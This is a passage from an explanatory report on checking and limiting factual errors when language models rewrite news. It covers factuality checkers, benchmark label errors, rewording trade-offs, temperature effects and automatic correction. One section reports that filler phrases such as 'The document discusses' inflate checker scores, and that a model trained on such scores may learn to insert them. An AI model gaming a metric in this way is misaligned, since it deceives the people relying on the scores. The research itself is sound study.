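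There is a better use for the labelling time. People can check all 120 flagged rewrites and a random 200 of the 880 that the checker let through. If they confirm 55 of the flags and find 3 bad rewrites among the 200, the estimate is

55 + 880 × 3/200 = 68.

This needs 320 labels and no assumptions about the checker, and its margin of error is roughly 13 rewrites. Labelling 320 rewrites chosen at random from all 1,000 would give a margin of about 23. The checker reduces the margin because it has sorted most of the bad rewrites into one small group.

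### What the benchmarks show

A balanced accuracy of 86.5% is higher than most published results. The main public benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which was used for the comparison in *MiniCheck*. It combines 11 datasets of documents paired with claims, and each pair has a yes-or-no label for whether the document supports the claim. Experts wrote all the labels, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. In *Bespoke MiniCheck*, Bespoke Labs puts its own small checker at the top of the leaderboard with 77.4%.

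General-purpose models have since scored somewhat higher. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten large models on nine of the tasks, with 300 examples from each. With a standard prompt, balanced accuracy ranged from 80.6% for o1 to 83.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 77.4% because of the choice of tasks. None of the ten models is newer than March 2026.

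The scores have hardly changed. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 81.3%, and so did GPT-5.4, a far stronger model. Language models may have hardly improved at checking a claim against a document, but it seems more likely, given what researchers have found in the labels, that the benchmark can no longer measure the improvement.

Suppose a newsroom used a checker whose sensitivity and specificity were both 82%. Among 1,000 rewrites with 68 bad ones, it would catch 56 of the bad ones but also flag 168 good ones, so three of every four flags would be false. A checker may do better on news rewrites, since the benchmark includes material that is harder to judge, such as expert answers and meeting transcripts. Even so, a newsroom should test a checker before relying on it.

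Checkers score much lower on FaithBench, the collection that labels borderline hallucinations separately. The best checker in its original tests had a balanced accuracy of 62%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. FaithBench includes only challenging examples, so these scores are a better guide to borderline cases than to ordinary work.

### Errors in the human labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined labels from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They first discarded about 42% of the examples because a model judged the claim impossible to verify as written. One such claim was "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" meant. They then built a balanced set of 1,749 examples from the rest and had four models judge each one. When a model disagreed with the human label and gave sound reasons,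 two people reviewed the example.

They reviewed 344 examples in this way. The original label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. That means 6.7% of the whole set was mislabelled and 9.1% was ambiguous. If those rates held for the full benchmark, and the ambiguous labels were no better than coin tosses, a perfect checker would agree with the labels only about 89% of the time. Scores of 81–83% would then be about 6 to 8 percentage points below what a perfect checker would get.

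Correcting the labels also changed the ranking. *MiniCheck* fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, behind larger models that had ranked below it. Some of this follows from the method. Seo and colleagues reviewed only labels that differed from the verdict of at least one of four models, so every correction moved a label toward some model's verdict, and wrong labels that matched all four verdicts stayed in. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models may well give similar verdicts.

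The news summaries had some of the worst labels. In the CNN/DailyMail sample, the number labelled unfaithful fell from 47 to 21 after the review, so annotators had often marked faithful claims as errors. In one ambiguous case, the annotator needed to know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club.

Annotators can also be too lenient with a summary that is mostly right, which Zhang and colleagues call averaging bias. The bias varied between benchmarks. The reviewer confirmed 24 of 27 suspicious sentences as errors in HaluEval and 5 of 10 in DiverSumm. The bias can also be large but hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues simulated labels for the CNN/DailyMail summaries, with 60% of the labels following the lenient rule. Even then, the average of the sentence verdicts had a correlation with those labels only 0.03 higher than the lowest verdict did.

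Lenient labels would make the bridge newsroom's estimated error rate too low, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the problem. If the annotators mistakenly label a third of the bad rewrites as good, the checker still flags most of them, but each of those flags now counts as a false alarm. Its measured specificity drops from 93% to about 91%. The formula then gives an error rate of 4.6% instead of 6.8%, because it can't correct for leniency in the labels.

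One remedy is to have people judge each sentence before they judge the whole rewrite. Two people should label each sentence independently, then discuss any disagreements. Seo and colleagues' annotators agreed on just 52.4% of the difficult examples in the first round. Many disagreements arose because the document left something out, a phrase had two meanings or the reader needed background knowledge, rather than from carelessness. The newsroom can put such cases in a separate category and report its error rate with and without them.

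Seo and colleagues spent about four minutes on each difficult example. At that pace, one person would need about 21 hours to label 320 rewrites, but short news stories should go faster.

### Scores that change when the facts don't

Many checkers give a score rather than a verdict, and rewording a summary can change its score even when the facts stay the same. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with five specialised checkers and a judge based on GPT-4o mini. They added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to the end of summaries. This raised the scores from *SummaC*, AlignScore, *MiniCheck* and UniEval by about 0.10–0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, comparable to the gain from correcting a real error. Replacing the whole summary with such a phrase raised the score by more than 0.2.

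Individual cases were more extreme. *MiniCheck* gave the claim that water has a "structural memory" a score of 0.005, which rose to 0.49 after the researchers added "The document discusses." They chose this example because it was striking, but a newsroom with a threshold of 0.4 would have let the altered claim through.

Adding a random sentence from the source to a bad summary also raised most of the scores, by about as much as fixing the error did or more, even though the error was still there. Judging a rewrite by its worst sentence should prevent this, as long as the checker scores each sentence separately. The phrases are a bigger concern for anyone who trains a model on a checker's score, because the model may learn to use them.

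The phrases hardly affected the GPT judge, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the article. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles with altered facts, each with two summaries. One summary repeated the altered fact, and the other gave the true fact, which the article no longer supported. The judge preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered. The 3.1% rate is low, but these cases matter to a newsroom because they include stories where the facts have changed since the model was trained.

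Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, looked for the opposite fault, a score that falls when nothing is wrong. They had GPT-4o make seven kinds of harmless edit to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. The edits included paraphrases, synonyms, shorter versions and negations that kept the original meaning. They then scored the original and edited summaries with six specialised checkers.

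None of the six checkers was fully stable. MiniCheck's scores moved least, though it had trouble with reworded negations, especially in court judgments. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on the judgments after paraphrasing, shortening or a reworded negation. UniEval mishandled negations in all three collections. The checkers were also less reliable on dense sentences that overlapped with many parts of the source.

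GPT-4o's edits may have introduced real errors. Mujahid and colleagues looked for them with an entailment model, which is itself a kind of checker and may have missed some, so some of the lower scores may be justified. They also did not test news articles or general-purpose models as judges. The result still matters for news because negations are common in it. "Cannot rule out a full replacement" and "a full replacement is still possible" mean the same thing, and a checker that accepts only the first will push editors toward copying the source's wording.

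### What a judge's confidence adds

A checker that gives only a verdict leaves the newsroom no way to adjust it. With a confidence score, the newsroom can choose how sure the checker must be before a story goes through. These invented settings for one checker show the trade-off for 1,000 rewrites with 68 bad ones:

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad rewrites missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
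| Strict | 95% | 80% | 3 | 186 |
| Middle | 80% | 93% | 14 | 65 |
| Lenient | 60% | 98% | 27 | 19 |

The strict setting makes sense for court reports, and the middle one might be enough for sports results. But the settings only offer a real choice if the confidence scores are spread out enough, and language models tend to produce scores close to certainty.

Hsiao found that two additions to the prompt help with this. One tells the judge that it has been overconfident in the past. The other asks it to argue that the claim is supported, then that it isn't, before deciding. *Calibration error* is the gap between the judge's stated confidence and how often it is right.

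| Judge | Balanced accuracy, standard → new prompt | Calibration error, standard → new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% → 80.2% | 8.0% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% → 81.9% | 12.7% → 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% → 82.7% | 10.2% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% → 83.0% | 13.1% → 11.2% |

Calibration improved in all ten models. The newer models kept their accuracy with the new prompt, while the older ones lost an average of 1.8 points. When Hsiao tested the additions separately, most of the improvement in calibration came from the one-sentence warning. These figures depend on the benchmark's labels, so a judge that is rightly confident about a mislabelled example looks overconfident.

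Some evidence suggests that a judge's score leaves out information the model has. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. They recorded the numbers inside each model just before it gave each rating, and trained a *probe*, a simple program, to predict experts' ratings from those numbers. For most of the qualities rated, the probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's ratings did.

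For consistency with the source, the quality that matters here, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.69 with Qwen but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 with Gemma, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The same articles could appear in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise an article or the system that summarized it. Probes also need access to the model's internals and a supply of expert ratings, so for now they are less useful as a newsroom tool than as a reason to distrust a judge's exact score.

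### Reading published hallucination rates

A published error rate depends on what the researchers counted. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, "the hallucination rate" could mean the 2.5% of sentences that the article contradicted, the 17.2% that it didn't fully support, or the 88% of Chrome's summaries with at least one such sentence.

The two best-known leaderboards differ in both task and judge:

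| | Vectara's leaderboard | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | summarize a document | write a long answer to a request, using only the supplied document |
| Judge | one checker, made by Vectara | several language models, with their scores combined |
| What counts against a model | a summary with a hallucination | an answer with unsupported content, or one that doesn't address the request |

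A model should score much better on a test of short summaries than on a test of long answers, because a short summary has fewer places to go wrong and can't fail by ignoring a question. Vectara also plans to update the checker for its *Hallucination Leaderboard* regularly, so rates from different years may not be comparable.

Changing a benchmark's judges can change its scores, as FACTS Grounding shows. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it with 1,719 examples, and the company's own Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 83.6%. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, combining several judges guards against a model favouring answers from its own family. In December 2025 Google published a second version with improved judges. Leading models scored 62–74% on it, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated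 summary of Google's paper. Models surely didn't get worse at using documents over that year, so the new judges were probably stricter and the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

Small differences on any leaderboard should be treated with caution, because the checker's own mistakes can outweigh them. Suppose one model makes errors in 2% of its summaries and another in 4%. A checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.93 would flag 8.5% of the first model's summaries and 9.9% of the second's, so the two would look about equal even though the second makes errors twice as often. If the checker were also slightly less accurate on one model's style, the order could reverse.

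#### The audit of AI assistants

The most widely quoted figure about AI and news, that 45% of AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem, comes from a different kind of test. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (Archer and De Tender, 2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy.

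The audit tested answers to news questions, not rewriting, so its 45% figure isn't the share of AI rewrites that contain errors. An assistant had to find its own sources, so it could give a wrong answer by faithfully repeating an outdated article. The accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit lists faults such as refusing a legitimate question, citing a source that readers can't easily open, and giving different answers to differently worded prompts. Most of these can't happen when an editor pastes in a story and asks for a shorter one.

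A newsroom can still borrow from the audit's criteria, which were accuracy, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and sourcing. If the labelling form also covered context and opinion, labellers would catch omissions like the one in ChatGPT's sentence about extreme weather.

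## Varying the wording without changing the facts

A word-for-word copy of the source would pass every check, but newsrooms usually want different wording. A phone alert has to be shorter than an article, and a version for schoolchildren needs simpler words. An outlet may have a house style, or may not want to publish the same agency text as its competitors. It may also need versions of one story for a website, a newsletter and a radio bulletin. Each time the model changes the wording, it may also change a fact, so a newsroom has to decide how much rewording to allow.

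### Measuring how much the wording has changed

*Abstractiveness* is how far the wording of a rewrite departs from the wording of its source. The simplest measure is the share of word pairs in the rewrite that don't appear in the source. Two other measures use copied fragments, which are the longest runs of words that the two texts share. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* gives the formulas for a text of n words with copied fragments of lengths f₁, f₂ and so on:

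coverage = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ

density = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ²

Coverage is the share of words that the model copied. Density gives more weight to long runs, which readers are more likely to recognise. Here are three rewrites of "Engineers said corrosion may have weakened two of its nine supports":

| Rewrite | New word pairs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion may have weakened two of its nine supports, engineers said. | 10% | 100% | 7.7 |
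| Two of the bridge's nine supports may be weaker because of corrosion, according to engineers. | 86% | 53% | 0.8 |
| Engineers said corrosion weakened two of its nine supports. | 13% | 100% | 5.0 |

The first rewrite copies a run of nine words and a run of two, so its density is (81 + 4) / 11 = 7.7. The second changes most of the wording and is still faithful. Every word in the third comes from the source, but the rewrite is wrong because it leaves out "may have". These measures describe only the wording, so an editor can't use them to check whether a rewrite keeps the facts.

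Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, proposed a refinement in July. They define a summary's abstraction as

SA = 2SO / (S + O) × (1 − c)³,

where S and O are the numbers of words in the summary and the source, and c is the share of the summary that also appears in the source. If c counts word pairs, the first rewrite above scores 0.01 and the second scores 8.0. The cube makes the score very sensitive to small differences between texts that are nearly all copied. But the score also depends heavily on length. For a 500-word article, a 30-word summary scores almost twice as high as a 15-word summary with the same share of new wording.

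Katwe and colleagues also divide (1 − c)³ for the model's summary by the value for a human-written one. They treat a ratio above 2 as a high risk of hallucination, and flagged 22 of 50 summaries by Pegasus, an older model. This test compares only wording, so a near-copy that dropped "may have" would almost certainly not be flagged. The share of new word pairs and the length of the longest copied run are easier to interpret. Both measures should exclude names, figures and direct quotations, which ought to match the source.

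### What happens when a model has to copy less

The most thorough test of the trade-off is by Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, which appeared in its final form in 2023. They took copies of BART that had learned from different collections of news summaries and made each one copy less by degrees. While the model wrote, the software multiplied the probability of a candidate summary by a penalty for each copied fragment:

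penalty = 2^(−f² / h²),

where f is the fragment's length and h is the length at which the penalty cuts the probability in half. With h = 4, a four-word fragment halves it and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. For the first two rewrites in the table above, the combined penalties are 0.025 and 0.59. The model would therefore choose the near-copy only if it had originally rated it about 24 times as likely as the freer version. Turning the penalty upside down rewards copying instead.

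They produced 17 sets of 600 summaries, or 10,200 in all. For each summary, three people who had passed a test compared one randomly chosen sentence with the article. The table shows two of the four models. Its measure of abstractiveness combines the share of one- to four-word sequences copied from the article with the longest series of words found in the same order in both texts.

| Setting | CNN/DailyMail: abstractiveness | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | XSum: abstractiveness | XSum: faithful |
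|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| No adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Every step away from copying made the summaries less faithful. The CNN/DailyMail model lost about 4 points when its abstractiveness rose from 17.6% to 43.5%, and another 10 when it rose to 70.8%. The XSum model's largest loss, about 6 points, came earlier, when the reward for copying was removed. In one of their examples, an article said that a zoo's panda cub had made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The two summaries that stayed closer to the article were correct, but the freest one said that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

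Training data made more difference than the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues used a trend line for each model to estimate its faithfulness at 50% abstractiveness, which was 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for the XSum model. The XSum model had learned from its training data to add facts, and making it copy more removed only some of them. Two other models were trained on the same summaries of groups of articles, one with the first 500 words of each group as input and the other with the first 800. The 500-word model scored 64.4% and the 800-word model 68.9%, probably because the shorter input left out more of the facts in the reference summaries.

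To compare systems, Dreyer and colleagues propose an adjusted score, (2F + A) / 3, where F is faithfulness and A is abstractiveness. This score is a poor guide for a newsroom because two points of new wording make up for one point of lost accuracy. The CNN/DailyMail model scores 66.7 without a penalty, with 9% of its sentences wrong, and 74.7 with the strong penalty, with 23% wrong.

The experiment may also overstate how much rewording reduces faithfulness today. The penalty pushed an old model away from its most probable words, whereas a current model can plan a paraphrase from the start.

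### When better scores come from more copying

If copying makes summaries more faithful, a new method can look good just because it copies more. To check for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, split a collection of news articles and headlines into four groups by how much each headline copied, then trained a separate BART model on each group, with no special training in accuracy. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators accepted 72% of its headlines as faithful. The model that copied most took 87% of its words from the source, and annotators accepted 89% of its headlines.

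The curve through these four models shows how faithful a system should be at each level of copying. The estimates in the last column below come from straight lines drawn between the four points.

| System | Words copied | Faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

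Loss truncation removes the training examples that the model finds hardest to reproduce, and DAE trains only on words that a checker accepts. Both beat ordinary BART by at least 3 points, but neither did better than its level of copying predicted. Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, did better than predicted. It had each of the four models write a headline and picked the least copied one that a checker accepted. The test used only 200 articles, so gaps of a point or two may be chance. On a separate collection of how-to articles, however, DAE did do better than predicted.

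A later paper, *FACTPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022), reports an improvement in accuracy that did not come entirely from more copying. Wan and Bansal corrected the reference summaries before training. If an article called a football coach only "Arteta" and the summary said "Mikel Arteta", their program removed the first name. They also trained the model to tell real summaries from versions with swapped names.

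In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023) trained models to prefer the more faithful of several candidate summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the score from a checker called FactCC rose from 49.1 to 60.7, and the summaries copied less than before. But the researchers had also used FactCC to rank the candidates for training, so part of the gain may be specific to that checker. A second checker showed a smaller improvement. It is also puzzling that Dixit and colleagues give an abstractiveness figure of 57.9% for ordinary BART, while Dreyer and colleagues measured about 17% on the same collection.

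### Tests with newer models

All these experiments used models from 2020 or earlier. No published study seems to have repeated them with a model from 2025 or 2026 rewriting news, so nobody knows how steep the curve is for the models that newsrooms now use.

The closest evidence comes from question answering. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* examined six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts, and the models that copied more tended to hallucinate less. Six models are too few to rule out other explanations. The researchers then tried different prompts, including one that had the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 copy relevant sentences and put them in a sensible order. That prompt's average score from two automatic checkers was 91.0, compared with 71.9 for a standard prompt.

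A third prompt allowed short linking phrases between the copied sentences, and the score fell to 80.5. Two of the other three models also lost points when they could add links. In news, a link such as "as a result" can add a claim that is in neither sentence. Some of the gap may come from the checkers, though, since Ladhak and colleagues saw automatic scores rise with copying.

*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) made three models from 2024 more likely to copy short pieces of the source. At each step, the method adds a bonus to the logit of any token that would complete a pair of tokens from the source. After "corrosion", for example, "may" would get the bonus and "weakened" would not. With Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus multiplied a token's weight by about 20, but it changed the model's first choice only about one time in ten. People who compared summaries of 50 articles with and without the method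 thought the method's version was more faithful in 9 cases and the ordinary version in 4, and saw no difference in the other 37. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would happen by chance about 27% of the time, though Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant.

People seem to avoid much of the trade-off between new wording and faithfulness. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers and found that 46% of the words in researchers' own summaries were new, compared with 39% for gpt-oss, one of the two models that copied least. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human judges rated summaries written by people as more faithful than those from all five models tested, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. These results suggest that the link between new wording and errors comes from how models write, and that better models could weaken it. But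 the two papers used different texts, so they don't prove that the same writers used more new words and were also more faithful.

### Does a lower temperature protect the facts?

The evidence conflicts on whether a low temperature makes a model more careful. Mohamed and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translate stories into French and back at five temperatures from almost zero to 1. The stories lost facts fastest at 1 and soon stopped losing them near zero. Belem and colleagues got the opposite result for certainty. When the model always picked the most likely word, certainty distortion in single sentences rose by 9–20%, and most of the extra changes made the text more certain.

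Both results can be right, because there are two kinds of error. One is a random slip, when the software happens to pick a word that the model considers unlikely. The other is a habit, when the model's own first choice is wrong. Lowering the temperature removes slips but makes habits more consistent. Suppose a story has 100 details that could go wrong:

| | Errors at temperature 1 | Errors at temperature 0 |
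|---|---|---|
| 90 facts, where the model gives the right word a 95% chance | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10 hedges, where it gives the stronger wording a 60% chance | 6 | 10 |

A low temperature leads to fewer wrong facts but more lost hedges, so the total number of errors hardly changes.

Repeated rewriting makes the difference larger. If nothing corrects the slips, five rounds at temperature 1 would damage about 20 of the 90 facts, while five rounds at temperature 0 would damage none. The model's habits do most of their harm in the first round, because after that the text already has the wording the model prefers. This is consistent with the results of the translation chains at temperatures near zero.

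The certainty experiment also had fewer slips to remove. Even at temperature 1, the software chose only from the most likely words, which together made up 90% of the probability. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it, and the tasks differed in other ways.

Other tests show small effects from changing the temperature. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Most models' scores stayed within 0.02, but on one set of questions the score of Falcon-7B, a weak model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The scores measured similarity between texts, so they could easily have missed a changed number or a lost "may".

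*Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano to rewrite personal documents. Without safeguards, a program detected 62 errors at temperature 0 and 45 at temperature 1. With safeguards, it detected 3 errors at temperature 0 and 6 at temperature 1. Error counts varied so much between documents that the paper is cautious about the trend.

An editor who uses a chatbot may not know what temperature it runs at. According to *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), people widely assume that ChatGPT uses 0.7, but OpenAI has not confirmed this, and DeepSeek's app does not state its setting either. A newsroom that controls the temperature should test a few values on its own stories and count lost hedges separately from wrong facts. Asking for specific changes is a better way to get varied text than raising the temperature, which adds variety everywhere,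 including in facts such as vote counts.

### Changing the form but not the facts

The safest variation comes from the order of the facts, the structure of the sentences and the reading level. The list of facts stays the same for every version, along with each fact's hedge and the name of whoever said it. These two fictional versions of the bridge story follow the same list. The first is for a newsletter about public spending:

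> Repairs to Harbour Street bridge are expected to cost £12.4m, compared with an estimate of £9.8m in 2024. Chief engineer Ana Reis said: "We cannot rule out a full replacement." Corrosion may have weakened two of the bridge's nine supports, according to engineers. The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the bridge for about 18 months.

The second is for radio:

> Harbour Street bridge is to close for about a year and a half. Councillors backed the closure by seven votes to four on Tuesday. Engineers said two of the bridge's nine supports may be weaker because of corrosion. The repairs are expected to cost £12.4m. In 2024 the estimate was £9.8m. Chief engineer Ana Reis said: "We cannot rule out a full replacement."

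Outside the quotation, 39% of the word pairs in the newsletter version and 68% of those in the radio version are new. The newsletter version reads differently mainly because it starts with the money, so it can keep safe phrases such as "may have weakened" and "voted 7–4". An editor who only wants a different opening doesn't need the model to replace every word.

Reordering sentences also has risks. If the sentence about corrosion comes first, "its" in "its nine supports" has nothing to refer to, and the model has to replace it with "the bridge's". A new order can also suggest a cause. Readers of "Corrosion may have weakened two supports. The council voted to close the bridge" may infer that the corrosion led to the vote, and a model may state that link by adding "so".

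The request for a style should describe the language and not the genre. In Belem and colleagues' tests, all five models changed certainty more often when they imitated a newspaper than when they simply paraphrased. "Use short sentences and common words" gives the model less reason to borrow a genre's habits than "write this like a tabloid". These instructions could be added to the prompt for the bridge story:

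> Write a version for radio. Start with the closure. Use short sentences and common words, with only one fact per sentence where possible.
>
> You may reorder the facts and restructure the sentences. Do not replace "may", "about", "expected" or "estimate" unless the new word means exactly the same. Do not add words such as "so", "because" or "after" to connect facts that the story does not connect.

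The last instruction still allows "may be weaker because of corrosion", since the source makes that connection itself.

### Generating many versions and filtering them

The alternative is to let the model write freely several times and discard the versions that a checker flags. Suppose that 15% of free rewrites contain an error, and that the checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.93, as in the earlier example. For 1,000 rewrites:

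| | Bad | Good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Discarded | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Passed | 30 | 790 | 820 |

Of the rewrites that pass, 30 in 820 are still wrong, or 3.7%. If p is the share that were wrong before the check, the general formula is

share still wrong = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

The filter removes four-fifths of the bad rewrites and 7% of the good ones, which is a good trade when another version costs almost nothing to generate. But if an outlet publishes five versions of a story and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version is wrong is 17%.

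#### Why the most original survivor is a risky choice

When several rewrites pass the filter, an editor who wants fresh wording might pick the one that copies least from the source. That can cancel much of the filter's benefit, because bad rewrites are more common among those that copy least.

Suppose half the rewrites stay close to the source and 5% of them are wrong, while the other half are very free and 25% are wrong. The average is still 15%. After the same check, 1.1% of the close rewrites that pass are wrong, compared with 6.7% of the free ones. Someone who always picks the most original rewrite that passes will nearly always pick a free one, so the error rate among their picks will be close to 6.7%, rather than the 3.7% for all rewrites that pass.

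The real figure could be higher, because checkers may also miss more errors in free rewrites. Kaliutau's judges approved far more altered passages when the surrounding text had changed too. If sensitivity fell to 0.60 on free rewrites, 12.5% of those that pass would be wrong.

This happened with Ladhak and colleagues' selector. With a loose threshold for accepting a headline, it chose headlines that copied only 55% of their words from the source, and annotators accepted 76.8% of them. They would have accepted about 82% if it had picked one of the four candidates at random. With a strict threshold, annotators accepted 88%, but the headlines copied 80% of their words, slightly more than ordinary BART's did.

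When people's judgments replaced the checker, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful and copied only 64% of their words. The 98% is a little high because the same judgments were used both to choose the headlines and to score them. Even so, the result means that a faithful and fairly original version was nearly always among the four, and that the weak point was the checker's ability to find it.

A newsroom should therefore decide in advance how much new wording it needs. For example, it could allow no copied run longer than eight words outside names, figures and quotations. Any remaining version that meets this limit is original enough, so the newsroom should choose among them based on accuracy. One option is to pick the version whose lowest-scoring claim scores highest. Without the limit on copying, this rule would tend to select the version that copied most.

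A second checker can then test the chosen version. If its errors were independent of the first checker's, it would cut the error rate among the free rewrites from 6.7% to about 1.5%. The real gain will be smaller because two checkers often miss the same errors, especially if both are language models. The second checker should work differently from the first, for example by comparing hedges and numbers with the source instead of giving another overall verdict.

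## Correction and human review before publication

When a check fails, a newsroom can delete the claim, repair it from the source, have the model write a new version, or send the problem to a person. Deletion and repair are enough for the six errors in the flawed version of the bridge story:

| Error | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "8–3" | repair | "7–4" |
| "18 months" | repair | "about 18 months" |
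| corrosion "had weakened" | repair | "may have weakened" |
| "a third more than the 2024 estimate" | repair | "up from a 2024 estimate of £9.8m" |
| "because of higher steel prices" | delete | |
| "We may need a full replacement" | repair | "We cannot rule out a full replacement" |

Deletion works when a claim has no basis and the rest of the sentence makes sense without it, but it works poorly when the claim is partly right. For example, cutting the whole sentence about corrosion because it lacks "may" would hide the possible damage from readers.

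A new version makes more sense when the model has misunderstood the story or joined many facts wrongly. The model should start again from the source, without the failed version in the conversation. After two failures, a person should take over, because a failure suggests that the story is hard to rewrite, and a rewrite of a hard story is more likely to be wrong even if it passes the checker. In the earlier filtering example, 15% of the rewrites contained an error, and 3.7% of those that passed the checker were still wrong. If a confusing source raised the error rate to 60%, 24% of the rewrites that passed would be wrong.

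Some problems should go to a person immediately, including any sign that the source is wrong and any flagged claim about a crime, a death or an accusation. All the checks have to run again after every repair, no matter who makes it, because a repaired sentence can contain a new error.

### Automatic correction

A language model can also make the corrections. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested two systems, CoVe and RARR, on 819 news summaries, many of which contained planted errors. Both systems have a model write questions about the summary, answer them from evidence, and revise the summary to fit the answers. RARR's prompt includes six worked examples and CoVe's includes none.

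The model, GPT-4o mini, answered the questions from its own knowledge, from the results of one of three search engines, or from the original article. A model judge then scored the corrected summaries for factuality out of 100, and an entailment model estimated the probability that each one contradicted a correct summary written by a person. The table shows the averages, with Bing as the example search engine.

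| Evidence | RARR: factuality | RARR: contradiction | CoVe: factuality | CoVe: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 62 | 40% | 45 | 42% |
| Short extracts from Bing | 60 | 35% | 46 | 35% |
| Passages from full web pages | 50 | 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Original article | 67 | 19% | 63 | 18% |

Both systems worked best with the original article as evidence. Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs a web search when the article isn't available, but their results only partly support this. Searching reduced contradictions, yet RARR's factuality score was higher when the model relied on its own knowledge. Full web pages gave the lowest factuality scores because they brought in irrelevant material.

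One summary described a struggling media company as "triumphant" and "thriving", and said its founder had been arrested over a scheme to "sell" it, where the correct version said "prop up". Using Bing, RARR fixed all three errors, but it also changed the correct word "scheme" to the milder "plan". CoVe added the founder's name, the company's closure and the departure of its chairman. CoVe's version also included both the arrest and a statement that there was no information about one.

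When 25 people rated ten corrected summaries from each system, RARR's averaged 0.68 out of 1 and CoVe's 0.54. Including examples of small edits in the prompt probably helps keep corrections small.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a newer system that makes even smaller changes. The system combines evidence from the source article, Wikipedia and a web search. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly this evidence contradicts each claim. If the average rating is above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, corrects the claim without changing the other words. The process can repeat up to three times.

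They tested it on 100 summaries from the same collection, 43 correct and 57 with an error. It left the correct ones unchanged. But the average factuality score for the wrong ones rose only from 67 to 69, and their average probability of contradiction fell only from 72% to 69%. A drop that small would result from fixing about two or three of the 57. With a Llama model in place of Qwen-Plus, the system made no edits.

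The rule for flagging claims may be part of the reason. If one model scores a claim 1 for contradiction and the other scores it 0, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim stays. The models also received only the first 2,000 characters of each article, or a little over 300 words, so they could miss evidence further down.

Xie and Ni report a factuality score of 82, compared with 67 for RARR when it used the original article. But they took RARR's score from the earlier paper, which used a different judge and more summaries. The uncorrected summaries already scored 81 with Xie and Ni's judge, so correction accounts for only one point of the 15-point gap.

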